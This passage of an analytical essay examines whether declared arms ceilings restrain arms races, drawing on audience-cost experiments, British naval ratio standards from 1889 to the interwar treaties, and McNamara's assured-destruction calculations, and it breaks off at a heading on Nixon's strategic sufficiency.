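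Rivals sometimes observe a limit that neither has formally agreed to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how this can happen, using an informal experiment in which people had to meet a friend in New York without having arranged a time or place. Most people chose Grand Central Station and almost everyone chose noon. The only advantage of these choices, called focal points, is that they are conspicuous enough for each person to expect the other to think of them too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the same reasoning to limited war. "No gas" is a workable limit because it is simple, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

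Zero, equality with a rival and a round number such as 1,000 warheads can all serve as focal points for arms limits. A declaration helps by drawing attention to one of several possible limits. It also makes a violation easier to recognise, especially when the limit is a round number, since going from 1,000 warheads to 1,001 is more noticeable than going from 873 to 874.

But a focal point may be unrelated to what a force has to do. Suppose a state has a ceiling of 200 warheads, and a rival's new missiles raise the number it needs to 213. No conspicuous number lies just above 200, so if the state builds 213, its rival has no obvious reason to expect it to stop there. The state may therefore stay at 200, or it may move to 250 or 300 and give its armed services more warheads than they need.

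### Do publics punish leaders who break their word?

A declared ceiling would be more credible if leaders faced audience costs, meaning that voters punished them for exceeding it. The political scientist Michael Tomz ran the first experiments on whether voters punish leaders for breaking public commitments, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He described to survey respondents a crisis in which one country had invaded another. Depending on the version, the president either stayed out from the start or threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Tomz randomly varied details such as the invader's motive and military power so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis. Backing down reduced approval by 16 percentage points compared with staying out, and the penalty grew if the president had escalated further before giving up.

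Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, tested an excuse for backing down. Some respondents read that the president had received new information showing that intervention was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed. The penalty for backing down then disappeared. Approval was 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a president who had never made a threat, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

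Both experiments concern threats to act, whereas a ceiling is a promise not to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both threats and promises. They randomly assigned 2,226 Americans, recruited online, to six versions of a similar invasion story.

| President's statement | President's action | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stays out | 51% |
| Will intervene | Stays out | 29% |
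| Will intervene | Stays out, citing new information | 65% |
| Will intervene | Intervenes | 53% |
| Will stay out | Intervenes | 41% |
| Will stay out | Intervenes, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, about half the 22 points lost for an empty threat. With new information, the loss for the broken promise fell to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Levy and colleagues also asked respondents who had read about no new information whether they thought the president had received some. They were 8 points more likely to think so after a broken promise to stay out than after an empty threat, so some people apparently assume this excuse without being told of it.

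A leader's excuse for backing down can be simple. According to *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

These results are discouraging for declared ceilings. A rival's gain is one of the most likely reasons for an owner to want more than its ceiling allows, and it also gives the owner new information to justify exceeding it. A president who exceeds a limit because a rival has doubled its arsenal should therefore expect much less political trouble than one who does so for no stated reason. The second case hardly matters to a rival, since few governments would want the extra weapons badly enough to exceed a limit without such a justification.

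None of these experiments involved an arms ceiling, so applying their results to one is an inference. Voters may care less about 30 extra warheads than about sending soldiers abroad, which would make the penalty even smaller. Or a party that opposes nuclear weapons might keep raising the issue for years, an effect no single survey can measure. Trager and Vavreck (2011) argue in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that the penalty for backing down matters only in comparison with the political cost of going to war, which Tomz did not measure. For a ceiling, the relevant comparison is with the political cost of appearing to leave the country exposed, which rises when a rival gains.

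An owner can make the excuse harder to use by saying in advance which of a rival's gains would not count. Preble and Ruiz's standard is the ability to harm each nuclear-armed state's ten largest population centres, so a rival's extra missiles would not count. Levy and colleagues suggest that voters may punish empty threats more heavily partly because a threat makes clear what will trigger action. A ceiling with stated exceptions should likewise make an unexcused breach easier to identify, although the exceptions also give the owner accepted grounds for exceeding it.

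Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that these costs were crucial in any of them. Other critics have found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat, and report that authoritarian governments do not interpret democratic threats as the theory requires. But leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid making the threat, so the largest audience costs may never appear in the historical record.

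In *You've Got to Know When to Fold 'Em*, Miller (2015) studied real leaders' careers, using more than 9,000 observations from 1919 to 1999, and found that leaders who gave in to foreign threats were generally more likely to lose office and to become targets again. This supports the idea that leaders are punished for foreign policy failures, but giving in to another state is different from breaking one's own promise. If anything, the finding suggests that a leader who keeps to a ceiling under pressure from a stronger rival could be the one who is punished.

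### How a declaration can accelerate building

A state may want more weapons than its ceiling allows because it fears that keeping to the ceiling will look weak. Jervis described Americans who accepted that their retaliatory force was safe but still wanted to match a Soviet build-up. They feared that other countries would take a failure to respond as a sign that the United States had given up the competition. If both superpowers believed that numerical superiority mattered in a confrontation, it would matter, because the side with more weapons would expect the other to back down.

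Jervis thought American officials could influence how other countries saw the nuclear balance, because those countries took their ideas about it largely from the American debate. In his view, if most American spokesmen said that a secure retaliatory force was enough and anything more was a waste of money, few allies would judge American power by the size of the stockpile. This is a good argument for declaring sufficiency early and consistently, but it is less helpful to a government whose own generals and opposition leaders keep saying that the rival is ahead.

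A declaration can also strengthen the armed services' claims at home. If a government with 250 warheads announces that up to 280 are adequate, the services may feel entitled to the other 30. A minister who funds only 260 then has to explain why the country should have less than its declared level. Ratios can be used the same way. Once Japanese officials had defined 70 per cent of American strength as the level needed for defence, a ratio of 60 per cent became evidence of insecurity, regardless of what Japan could afford.

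A published number gives a rival that wants to overtake the owner a target. If destroying each warhead takes two, as Pahwa assumes, the rival would need 560 to attack a force of 280. If the owner had kept its number secret and the rival knew only that it lay between 200 and 400, a cautious planner would ask for 800. Publication therefore reduces the cost of a disarming force and may make one affordable. By contrast, a credible number gives a rival that only wants to be safe one less reason to prepare for a force of 400. If the owner hides its weapons on submarines, knowing the number is of little use to an attacker.

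A promise to match a rival's building can fail because the rival does not believe it. Suppose the owner promises to add 1.6 ships for every ship its rival adds, and the rival cares only about the difference between the two fleets. If the rival adds ten ships and the owner keeps its promise, the rival ends up six ships worse off, so a rival that was sure of a response would not build. But a rival that sees only an even chance of a response expects to gain two ships (10 − 0.5 × 16), and it will build whenever it puts the probability of a response below 62.5 per cent. If the owner then keeps its promise, it adds 16 ships, and the two navies end up with 26 more ships between them than if the rival had believed the promise.

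## Did naval ratio standards restrain battleship building?

Many surviving cabinet letters and parliamentary debates about the British navy show what ministers did when a rival gained. Britain adopted a two-power standard in 1889, replaced it with a 60 per cent superiority over Germany in 1909, and accepted a ratio fixed by treaty in 1922. The first two standards set a minimum for Britain's own fleet, while the treaty set a maximum for every signatory.

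### The two-power standard

On 7 March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister responsible for the navy, asked the House of Commons for 70 new ships at a cost of £21.5 million. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Hamilton had studied his predecessors' speeches and found they shared the idea that the fleet should at least equal the combined strength of any two other countries. In practice this meant France and Russia. That May Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which provided for ten battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats by April 1894.

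Only a year earlier, an official statement in Hansard had called Britain's naval superiority "undoubted" and predicted that it would grow. Over the following year, admirals, journalists and the London Chamber of Commerce ran a public campaign. In *The Anatomy of Panic*, O'Shea (2017) argues that such scares gave the navy the political support it needed to expand.

Hamilton doubted that all the dockyards of Europe could complete such a programme in the time, and thought that merely announcing it would show rivals the "utter futility" of trying to compete. The government put the programme into an Act partly to make it harder to abandon. Lord Randolph Churchill, a former chancellor of the exchequer, objected that no Parliament could bind the next one. The serving chancellor conceded this, but replied that reversing a decision of the House was a different matter from reversing an ordinary government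 decision. Another MP pointed out that a bigger fleet loses more value each year, so Britain would have to spend more permanently just to stay at the new standard.

The Act clearly failed to deter France and Russia. By the time Britain had completed ten battleships and had three more under construction or planned, the two countries had begun twelve and planned another three. The evidence that the Act provoked them into building these ships is weaker. Hamilton himself had said in 1889 that battleship building was already reviving abroad, partly because of new guns and explosives, and France also had Germany and Italy to worry about.

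The standard was also vague enough for ministers to disagree about whether Britain met it. In late 1892 Sir William Harcourt, the chancellor, counted 19 completed British battleships against 11 French and Russian ones. The Admiralty left Britain's second-class battleships out of its tables because their guns were obsolete. The Treasury and the Admiralty also disagreed about ships under construction and about whether France and Russia would fight together. O'Shea reports that they never settled the figures, but Harcourt kept the naval budget level and delayed a new programme by a year.

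The delay did not last. Press Association's *Strengthening the British Navy* reported that in December 1893 Hamilton, now in opposition, claimed France and Russia were building 28 large ships against Britain's four. A speaker in the same debate thought the fleet would still match any two European navies, but with very little margin (Hansard). William Gladstone, the prime minister, offered to spend £2.25 million more on the navy than he considered normal. The Admiralty wanted about £4 million, and its board was ready to resign. Gladstone resigned instead in March 1894, publicly citing poor health.

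The new programme cost about £31 million over five years, over 40 per cent more than the 1889 programme, which was supposed to make competition futile. It began with seven first-class battleships. The Spectator reported that the government justified it by the growth of foreign fleets and the apparent alignment of France with Russia. Ministers did not publish the full plan this time. They believed the 1889 Act had prompted other countries to match it, and said they wanted to avoid doing so again. Hamilton thought the secrecy was pointless because foreign governments would find out anyway.

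By 1896 the standard had become routine. In *Naval Administration*, Admiral Sir Vesey Hamilton described equality with the next two powers as a tacitly accepted basis for the fleet, and wrote that Britain's shipbuilding must always follow whatever ratio it used. Some campaigners already wanted five ships for every three the rivals had.

### Tirpitz's risk fleet and the scare of 1909

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz led Germany's naval challenge, designing a series of navy laws beginning in 1898. Under what became known as the risk theory, Britain would avoid a war if the German fleet could damage the Royal Navy badly enough to expose Britain to its other rivals, even if the fleet could not defeat the Royal Navy. The theory depended on France and Russia remaining hostile to Britain, but Britain settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

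Sondhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that many naval strategists believed a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle. Tirpitz therefore based his plan on two-thirds of British strength, the point at which he thought Germany would be safe from a British attack. He was deliberately vague in public about how large a fleet he ultimately wanted, so this was only partly a declared threshold.

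The laws raised the German target in stages. The 1898 law provided for 19 battleships and the 1900 law for 38. By 1908 the plan was for 58 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). The 1908 law also cut the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20 and set a rate of four new capital ships a year until 1911. Tirpitz hoped that fixing the building programme by law would stop future parliaments from reducing it by withholding money.

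Britain at first responded by building less. Its Liberal government wanted money for social programmes and cut annual construction from four capital ships in 1905–06 to three and then, in 1908–09, to two. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, had made earlier battleships obsolete, and the British lead in the new type seemed large enough. But at the end of 1908 Germany had nine of the new ships under construction, while Britain had ten built or building.

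The Admiralty asked for six ships in the 1909–10 budget. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, wanted no more than four. As reports spread that Germany was secretly starting ships early, the Admiralty raised its request to eight. The cabinet compromised on four, with another four to follow if German building made them necessary. The opposition campaigned on the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait". In July 1909, having received no German offer, the government asked Parliament for the other four. Australia and New Zealand each paid for one more.

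| Estimate of German capital ships | Number |
|---|---|
| Prime minister Asquith, for spring 1912 | 17 |
| Opposition leader Balfour, for spring 1912 | 21 |
| Tirpitz, for late 1912 | 13 |
| Actually completed by the end of April 1912 | 9 |

The last row counts ships from Sondhaus's list, excluding the Blücher, a hybrid that the British classed as a battlecruiser. Sondhaus found that Germany had started only one dreadnought early, a month before the ship's budget year. In 1909, British ministers built ships to counter German ones that did not exist, whereas American officials in Wohlstetter's study usually underestimated Soviet missiles.

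They had also changed what they counted. A letter in The Spectator (1909) complained that the debate compared only dreadnoughts and ignored Britain's older battleships, so the House could not judge the relative strength of the two navies. With the older ships included, Britain was comfortably ahead. Ministers had also not said how many German ships would make the last four British ships necessary, and new Italian and Austro-Hungarian programmes helped persuade them to build those four.

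In April 1909 the Admiralty replaced the two-power standard with a 60 per cent superiority over Germany in capital ships. Germany could then have at most 62.5 per cent of British strength, slightly less than the two-thirds Tirpitz sought. If Germany had 18 ships, Britain could have no more than 27 under Tirpitz's ratio but needed 29 under its own standard. Multiplying the two targets (1.6 × 0.667) gives 1.07, and in Richardson's model a race never settles if this product is above 1.

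Such a small gap looks negotiable, and Sondhaus thinks the race would probably have ended if numbers had been the only problem. Tirpitz had first offered a ratio of 4:3, but by late 1909 he accepted 3:2. However, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have undermined Britain's understandings with France and Russia. Britain wanted a naval agreement with no political conditions.

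### Churchill's 60 per cent and his rule for extra ships

The new standard became public in March 1912, when Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, presented the naval budget. He told the Commons that the two-power standard had suited a time when France and Russia were the most likely enemies. He considered that, if applied only to Europe, it was inadequate against a single strong navy close to Britain. He said people had stretched it to include the United States to justify recent building, which made it unrealistic.

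Churchill called naval standards "necessary, though arbitrary guides". He expected the 60 per cent standard for new ships to rise, because it was enough only while Britain had so many good older ships, and these were aging. He also warned that percentages could mislead in wartime, when what mattered was how many ships remained after losses on both sides. If 16 ships fight 10 and each side loses 10, the stronger side still has six and the weaker has none.

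Churchill added a reaction rule for any ships Germany built beyond its existing law: Britain would lay down two for each one. Under the 60 per cent standard alone, two extra German ships would have required just over three British ones. Churchill promised four. Hansard gives the schedules for the following six years:

| German ships added to the law | German total | British ships in each year | British total |
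|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 21 |
| Two | 14 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 |
| Three | 15 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 27 |

The rule also meant that Britain would build less if Germany did, so Churchill offered to build nothing in 1913 if Germany also built nothing. He estimated that the pause would save Germany £6 million to £7 million.

Some listeners took the speech as a threat. Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral and MP, called the two-for-one proposal an insult to Germany (Press Association's *The Navy Estimates*). Another MP congratulated Churchill for accepting in principle the "two keels to one" ratio that the Navy League, a pressure group, had demanded for years (Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13 Progress*). But Churchill had explicitly rejected that ratio for the fleet as a whole.

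Germany passed a new navy law a few months later, adding three battleships and more crews. This is weak evidence that the declaration failed, because Churchill already considered additional German ships almost certain when he spoke. What each side built afterwards is a better test. Germany's programmes contained two capital ships in 1912–13 and three in 1913–14. Britain paid for four and then five, as Churchill had said it would if Germany added two ships. The Malay states paid for another in 1912–13.

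The next table adds up each country's programmes from 1905–06 onwards, using Sondhaus's list. It includes the ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay states paid for, and again leaves out the Blücher.

| Programmes up to and including | British ships | German ships | British superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | 12 | 9 | 33% |
| 1909–10 | 22 | 13 | 69% |
| 1910–11 | 27 | 17 | 59% |
| 1911–12 | 32 | 21 | 52% |
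| 1912–13 | 37 | 23 | 61% |
| 1913–14 | 42 | 26 | 62% |

On this count, Britain had fallen below its own standard by the time Churchill announced it, but later met it again. At the end of July 1914, Britain had completed 29 ships to Germany's 18, a superiority of 61 per cent. Without the Australian and New Zealand ships, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Britain therefore met its standard only by counting these ships, although it had insisted in earlier talks with Germany that such ships were additional to its own programme and should not be counted.

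In 1913 Churchill repeated the offer of a year without building, but Germany never accepted it, so no one learned whether Britain would have kept its promise to cut. But the ratio seems to have become a focal point. The Spectator reported Churchill as saying in 1913 that the two governments practically agreed on relative strength, although they had made no bargain, which Sondhaus confirms. Tirpitz had offered to stop at five squadrons if Britain stopped at eight, exactly a 60 per cent superiority, but the proposal was too vague for Britain to answer.

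Tirpitz had always meant to pass another law before the German rate fell to two ships a year, and the 1912 law only partly offset that drop. Churchill's rule may have helped restrain Germany by making extra ships look futile. Germany also had trouble paying for them. Its parliament had rejected a 1909 tax reform meant partly to fund the fleet, and in 1913 it approved a large and expensive expansion of the army.

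### Did the standards help the Treasury or the admirals?

Finance ministers could use a standard to argue that the navy already had enough ships. Harcourt did this in 1892, and the Liberals cut the programme between 1906 and 1908 while Britain still comfortably met the two-power standard in battleships of all types. The 60 per cent standard also gave the cabinet an answer to people who wanted two British ships for every German one. Germany had 21 ships in March 1912, so Britain would have needed 42 to meet their demand, compared with 34 under the 60 per cent standard. The eight extra ships would have cost roughly £17 million, at the cost per ship implied by Churchill's estimate of German savings.

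These savings are real only if the cabinet would otherwise have followed the Navy League's advice, and there is little sign that it would have. The Treasury's successes were also short-lived. Harcourt's lasted a year, and the cuts of 1906–08 ended with a single programme of eight ships.

The Admiralty also won the last dispute before the war. In the winter of 1913–14 Lloyd George opposed Churchill's request for four more battleships. Asquith urged Churchill to give something up, but Churchill felt he had already cut as much as possible (International Churchill Society (2015)). He got the four ships, in the largest naval budget ever presented to the Commons (The Spectator (1914)). Naval spending had risen from about £34 million in 1907–08 to more than £51 million. By then the standard favoured the Admiralty, because a chancellor who refused the ships would have been rejecting a level the government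 had publicly called necessary.

It is harder to show that the standards caused the battleship building. Parliament paid for the eight ships of 1909–10 because it believed a false forecast of German strength, and the cabinet had agreed to the first four, and provisionally to the other four, before the Admiralty adopted the 60 per cent standard. Any British government would probably have built more ships in response to a growing German fleet. Churchill's two-for-one rule is the clearest exception, because he promised more ships than the ratio required. For the three battleships Germany added, the difference was about one ship over six years.

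### Ratios fixed by treaty

After the First World War, Britain gave up its claim to superiority over every other navy and aimed to equal the strongest. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 formalized this parity, allowing Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also banned new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

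There is much better evidence that this ceiling restrained the countries that adopted it. The United States gave up thirteen capital ships under construction, converting two into aircraft carriers, and sank the three-quarters-finished battleship Washington in 1924. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had ordered in 1921, and Japan abandoned a plan for a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships. Money was short in all three countries, so some of these ships might never have been completed anyway. But no earlier British standard had led a government to scrap a ship it was already building.

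Japan's navy thought 60 per cent of American strength was too low. Its planners assumed that an attacker crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, too little to attack safely. At 60 per cent, it would be 67 per cent stronger. Both the reasoning and the resulting number are close to Tirpitz's. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, nevertheless accepted 60 per cent after Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. American codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for that ratio.

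The treaty left room for competition in smaller ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. The major navies soon began building cruisers to exactly these limits, which became the normal design. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to cap the total, largely because Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, 25 to work with the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade.

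At the London conference of 1930, Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government accepted 50 cruisers, although Britain's trade routes were as long as before. The government wanted an agreement and was willing to take more risk to get it, which suggests that 70 had never been a strict minimum. The treaty also had an escape clause that let a country exceed its limits if building by a non-member threatened its security.

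The London treaty allowed Japan close to 70 per cent of American strength in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Japanese naval staff accused the government of overriding its authority, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of the wound. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused it equality.

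The ratio had also become less acceptable to Japan. The United States had built well below its limits for years, so Japan's actual naval strength was more than 60 per cent of America's. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits, which would reduce Japan's relative strength towards 60 per cent. This was only one reason for Japan's decision, since many of its officers had opposed the ratio from the start.

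The limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year Japan laid down the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the American fleet, more than Japanese shipyards could match. Japan then faced the prospect of falling far below the 60 per cent ratio it had rejected.

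## Did American and Soviet sufficiency doctrines limit Cold War arsenals?

Britain's naval standards rose with its rivals' fleets. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense instead based its threshold on a task. Under the doctrine of assured destruction, American nuclear forces were adequate if they could absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society.

### How McNamara's office calculated assured destruction

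Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson in a top-secret memorandum of December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that the United States should meet the assured destruction requirement in full, against China as well as the Soviet Union. After that, the armed services would have to justify any further missiles or bombers by how much those weapons would reduce the damage to the United States in a war.

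McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, but he judged that killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. These percentages changed during the decade, and the one for industry rose before it fell.

| Date | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30% | 50% |
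| December 1964 | 25% | More than two-thirds |
| Late 1960s | 20–25% | 50% |

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the method in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, they called the final percentages a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

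Analysts then estimated how much damage different numbers of warheads would do. The next table compares the estimates in the 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published, with those in the book. The book measures attacks in equivalent megatons. A one-megaton warhead counts as one equivalent megaton, and the measure adjusts for other sizes because a warhead's blast damage grows more slowly than its explosive power.

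| One-megaton warheads delivered | Population killed (1964) | Industry destroyed (1964) | Population killed (book) | Industry destroyed (book) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 47% | 77% |

In the book's figures, going from 400 to 800 warheads kills another 9 per cent of the population but destroys only 1 per cent more of industry. The returns diminish because the largest cities are targeted first, and the 100 largest Soviet cities held 64 per cent of the country's industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, an attacker would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

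The figure of 400 warheads became closely associated with assured destruction, but the criterion required fewer. Interpolation between the rows of the book's table gives about 290 delivered warheads to kill 25 per cent of the population and about 180 to kill 20 per cent. Beyond roughly 400, additional warheads added little.

Last, McNamara's staff worked back from delivered warheads to the force the United States had to own. They used much the same method as the force-sizing formula but added an allowance for weapons not on alert. They calculated how large each type of force would have to be to attack about 150 cities on its own.

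| Force | Needed against existing defences | Needed against improved defences | Held in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman land-based missiles | 540 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Polaris submarine missiles | 640 | 640, plus ten more submarines | 656 |
| B-52 bombers with a new missile | 160 | 500 | About 600 long-range bombers of all types |

The Minuteman figure of 950 also assumes that the Soviet Union would fire 300 missiles at the American silos. According to Davis (1973), the United States kept each of the three forces strong enough to achieve assured destruction alone. This protected the country against the failure of any one force, but it also meant buying enough weapons to do the same job about three times.

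### Did the criterion size the force or justify it?

McNamara chose the missile numbers before he settled on the criterion. In the autumn of 1961 he recommended 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles, the same totals the United States later reached (the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*). At the time he justified them by counterforce, meaning attacks on enemy forces rather than cities, and explicitly rejected minimum deterrence.

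In October 1963, Carl Kaysen, a White House national security official, pointed out in comments published by the State Department that the Pentagon had justified its missile programme by counterforce in 1961, by limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and by assured destruction in 1963. Over those three years, the planned force went from 1,987 missiles to 2,163 and then to 1,972, while the estimated number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. Kaysen suspected that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by changing the rationale but not the numbers.

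Two drafts from 1963 support this suspicion. Both estimate what American forces would do to the Soviet Union under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

| Minuteman missiles | Population killed (August) | Industry destroyed (August) | Population killed (November) | Industry destroyed (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 30% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 25% | 45% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Not given | Not given | 30% | 51% |
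| 1,200 | 30% | 51% | 32% | 53% |

The August draft estimated that the 1,200 missiles McNamara was requesting would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 per cent of Soviet industry. The November draft set the criterion for sufficiency at 30 and 50 per cent, almost exactly the same figures. The analysts may have reached those percentages independently, but they could easily have taken them from the August table. By November, revised estimates showed that 1,000 missiles would meet the criterion, but McNamara still asked for 1,200.

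The pessimistic assumptions also accounted for much of the missile requirement. Budget director Kermit Gordon pointed out in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* (1963) that the United States could meet the criterion without any Minuteman missiles if events went as expected. Kaysen counted six assumptions in the pessimistic case. If they were independent, the chance of all six coming true was one in 64, even if each was as likely as the expected outcome.

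McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara picked 1,000 because Congress would find it acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have shown it was strategically necessary. Michael Krepon's *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes this account and calls 1,000 a "nice, round number", which a congressman could remember and defend more easily than 950.

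The criterion also did not determine how the United States would have used its weapons. In his 1963 report on strategic forces, quoted by the State Department, McNamara wrote that the calculation did not reflect actual targeting. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) found that war plans stayed essentially the same from 1962 to 1968, and that in 1968 the United States aimed only 7 per cent of its land-based missiles at cities and economic targets.

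### Resisting the Air Force

The criterion was more useful for refusing weapons than for deciding how many to buy. Under counterforce, the Air Force could keep arguing for more weapons because each new Soviet missile site was another target. Njolstad describes repeated, costly requests for more Minuteman missiles and a supersonic bomber. According to Bundy, the missile totals the Air Force wanted ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

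McNamara used a table of diminishing returns to assess what each addition to the arsenal would achieve. In 1964 he calculated that the missiles already authorised could kill 105 million Soviet citizens and destroy about 78 per cent of Soviet industry after a first strike. Sending the bombers against cities as well would deliver about 600 more weapons but destroy only one or two per cent more of industry. He therefore saw little case for a new bomber force, which would have cost between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion over five years. He also held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, turning down another 200 that would have cost $1.3 billion.

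The limit was 1,400 missiles below the Air Force's lowest figure. That gap probably overstates the limit's effect, because a service that expects cuts has reason to ask for too much. Some civilian officials wanted fewer missiles than McNamara did. Gordon recommended slowing the programme, but acknowledged that Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further growth in strategic forces. Kaysen thought McNamara's figures might simply be the lowest the services would tolerate.

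The criterion also left room for a large surplus of weapons. In his 1967 speech McNamara said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, so delivering 400 required fewer than one in five to get through. He considered American forces "far more than adequate" for assured destruction (the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*).

### The Soviet build-up of 1965–72

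A rival's gain soon tested the limit. The next table uses rounded estimates from the annual *Military Balance* of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation. The American land-based total from 1967 consists of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older Titans.

| Year | US land-based | US submarine | Soviet land-based | Soviet submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 854 | 496 | 270 | 120 |
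| 1966 | 904 | 592 | 300 | 125 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | 460 | 130 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 800 | 130 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,050 | 160 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,300 | 280 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,510 | 440 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,527 | 560 |

The Soviet missile total rose from less than a third of the American total to 22 per cent above it. American officials did not expect so large an increase. In late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 660 and 1,000 land-based missiles in 1971. It actually had about 1,500.

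The United States still did not change its launcher totals, partly because its planners had allowed for a faster Soviet build-up than they expected. In a separate memorandum on missile defence, McNamara told Johnson that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in hardened silos faster than intelligence had forecast, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case that the American programme was based on.

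Building more silos would also have been a poor answer to the Soviet build-up. McNamara's staff compared the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of payload, the warheads and other equipment a missile carries. For payload that was on alert and reliable, Minuteman cost $6.2 million and Polaris $31.8 million. When they counted only payload that would survive a heavy Soviet attack, Minuteman's cost rose to $62 million because nine-tenths of its payload would be lost. Polaris still cost $31.8 million because the Soviet Union could not find the submarines. The Soviet gain therefore made the limit on land-based missiles easier to keep.

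A limit on submarines was a greater sacrifice. McNamara could have added ten boats for about $2.4 billion over five years, and their missiles would have been well protected. He decided to wait, but he could increase the force more cheaply by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

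The United States deployed its first MIRVs on Minuteman III in 1970 and on the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971. Minuteman III carried three warheads and Poseidon usually about ten. The next table gives approximate totals before and after these missiles replaced most of the older ones. It counts the three warheads on some Polaris missiles as one, because all three were aimed at the same target.

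| Missile | Launchers in 1967 | Warheads in 1967 | Launchers in 1978 | Warheads in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan and single-warhead Minuteman | 1,054 | 1,054 | 504 | 504 |
| Minuteman III | 0 | 0 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Polaris | 656 | 656 | 160 | 160 |
| Poseidon | 0 | 0 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of independently targetable warheads on missiles more than quadrupled while the number of launchers stayed the same. McNamara had not broken any promise, because his limit applied to launchers. But for Soviet planners, the number of warheads that could reach their targets mattered at least as much as the number of silos.

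Assured destruction can explain some of this increase. In late 1966 McNamara worried that the Soviet Union might deploy more than 4,000 defensive interceptors by 1972 and put six accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles. But Nitze recalled that the heavy Soviet defences never appeared, and the United States kept adding MIRVs after a 1972 treaty restricted missile defences. Njolstad notes that officials first valued MIRVs for attacking Soviet forces and later stressed penetrating defences. He leaves open whether the military ever gave up the original purpose.

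Little evidence suggests that announcing the American limit of 1,054 land-based missiles slowed the Soviet Union, which passed that number and kept building. Kaysen had expected modest changes in the American total to matter little to Moscow unless Washington explicitly told the Soviets it was lowering its goal. McNamara's public statements probably did more to help Congress accept a fixed number than to persuade Soviet planners to choose one.

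### Nixon's "strategic sufficiency"

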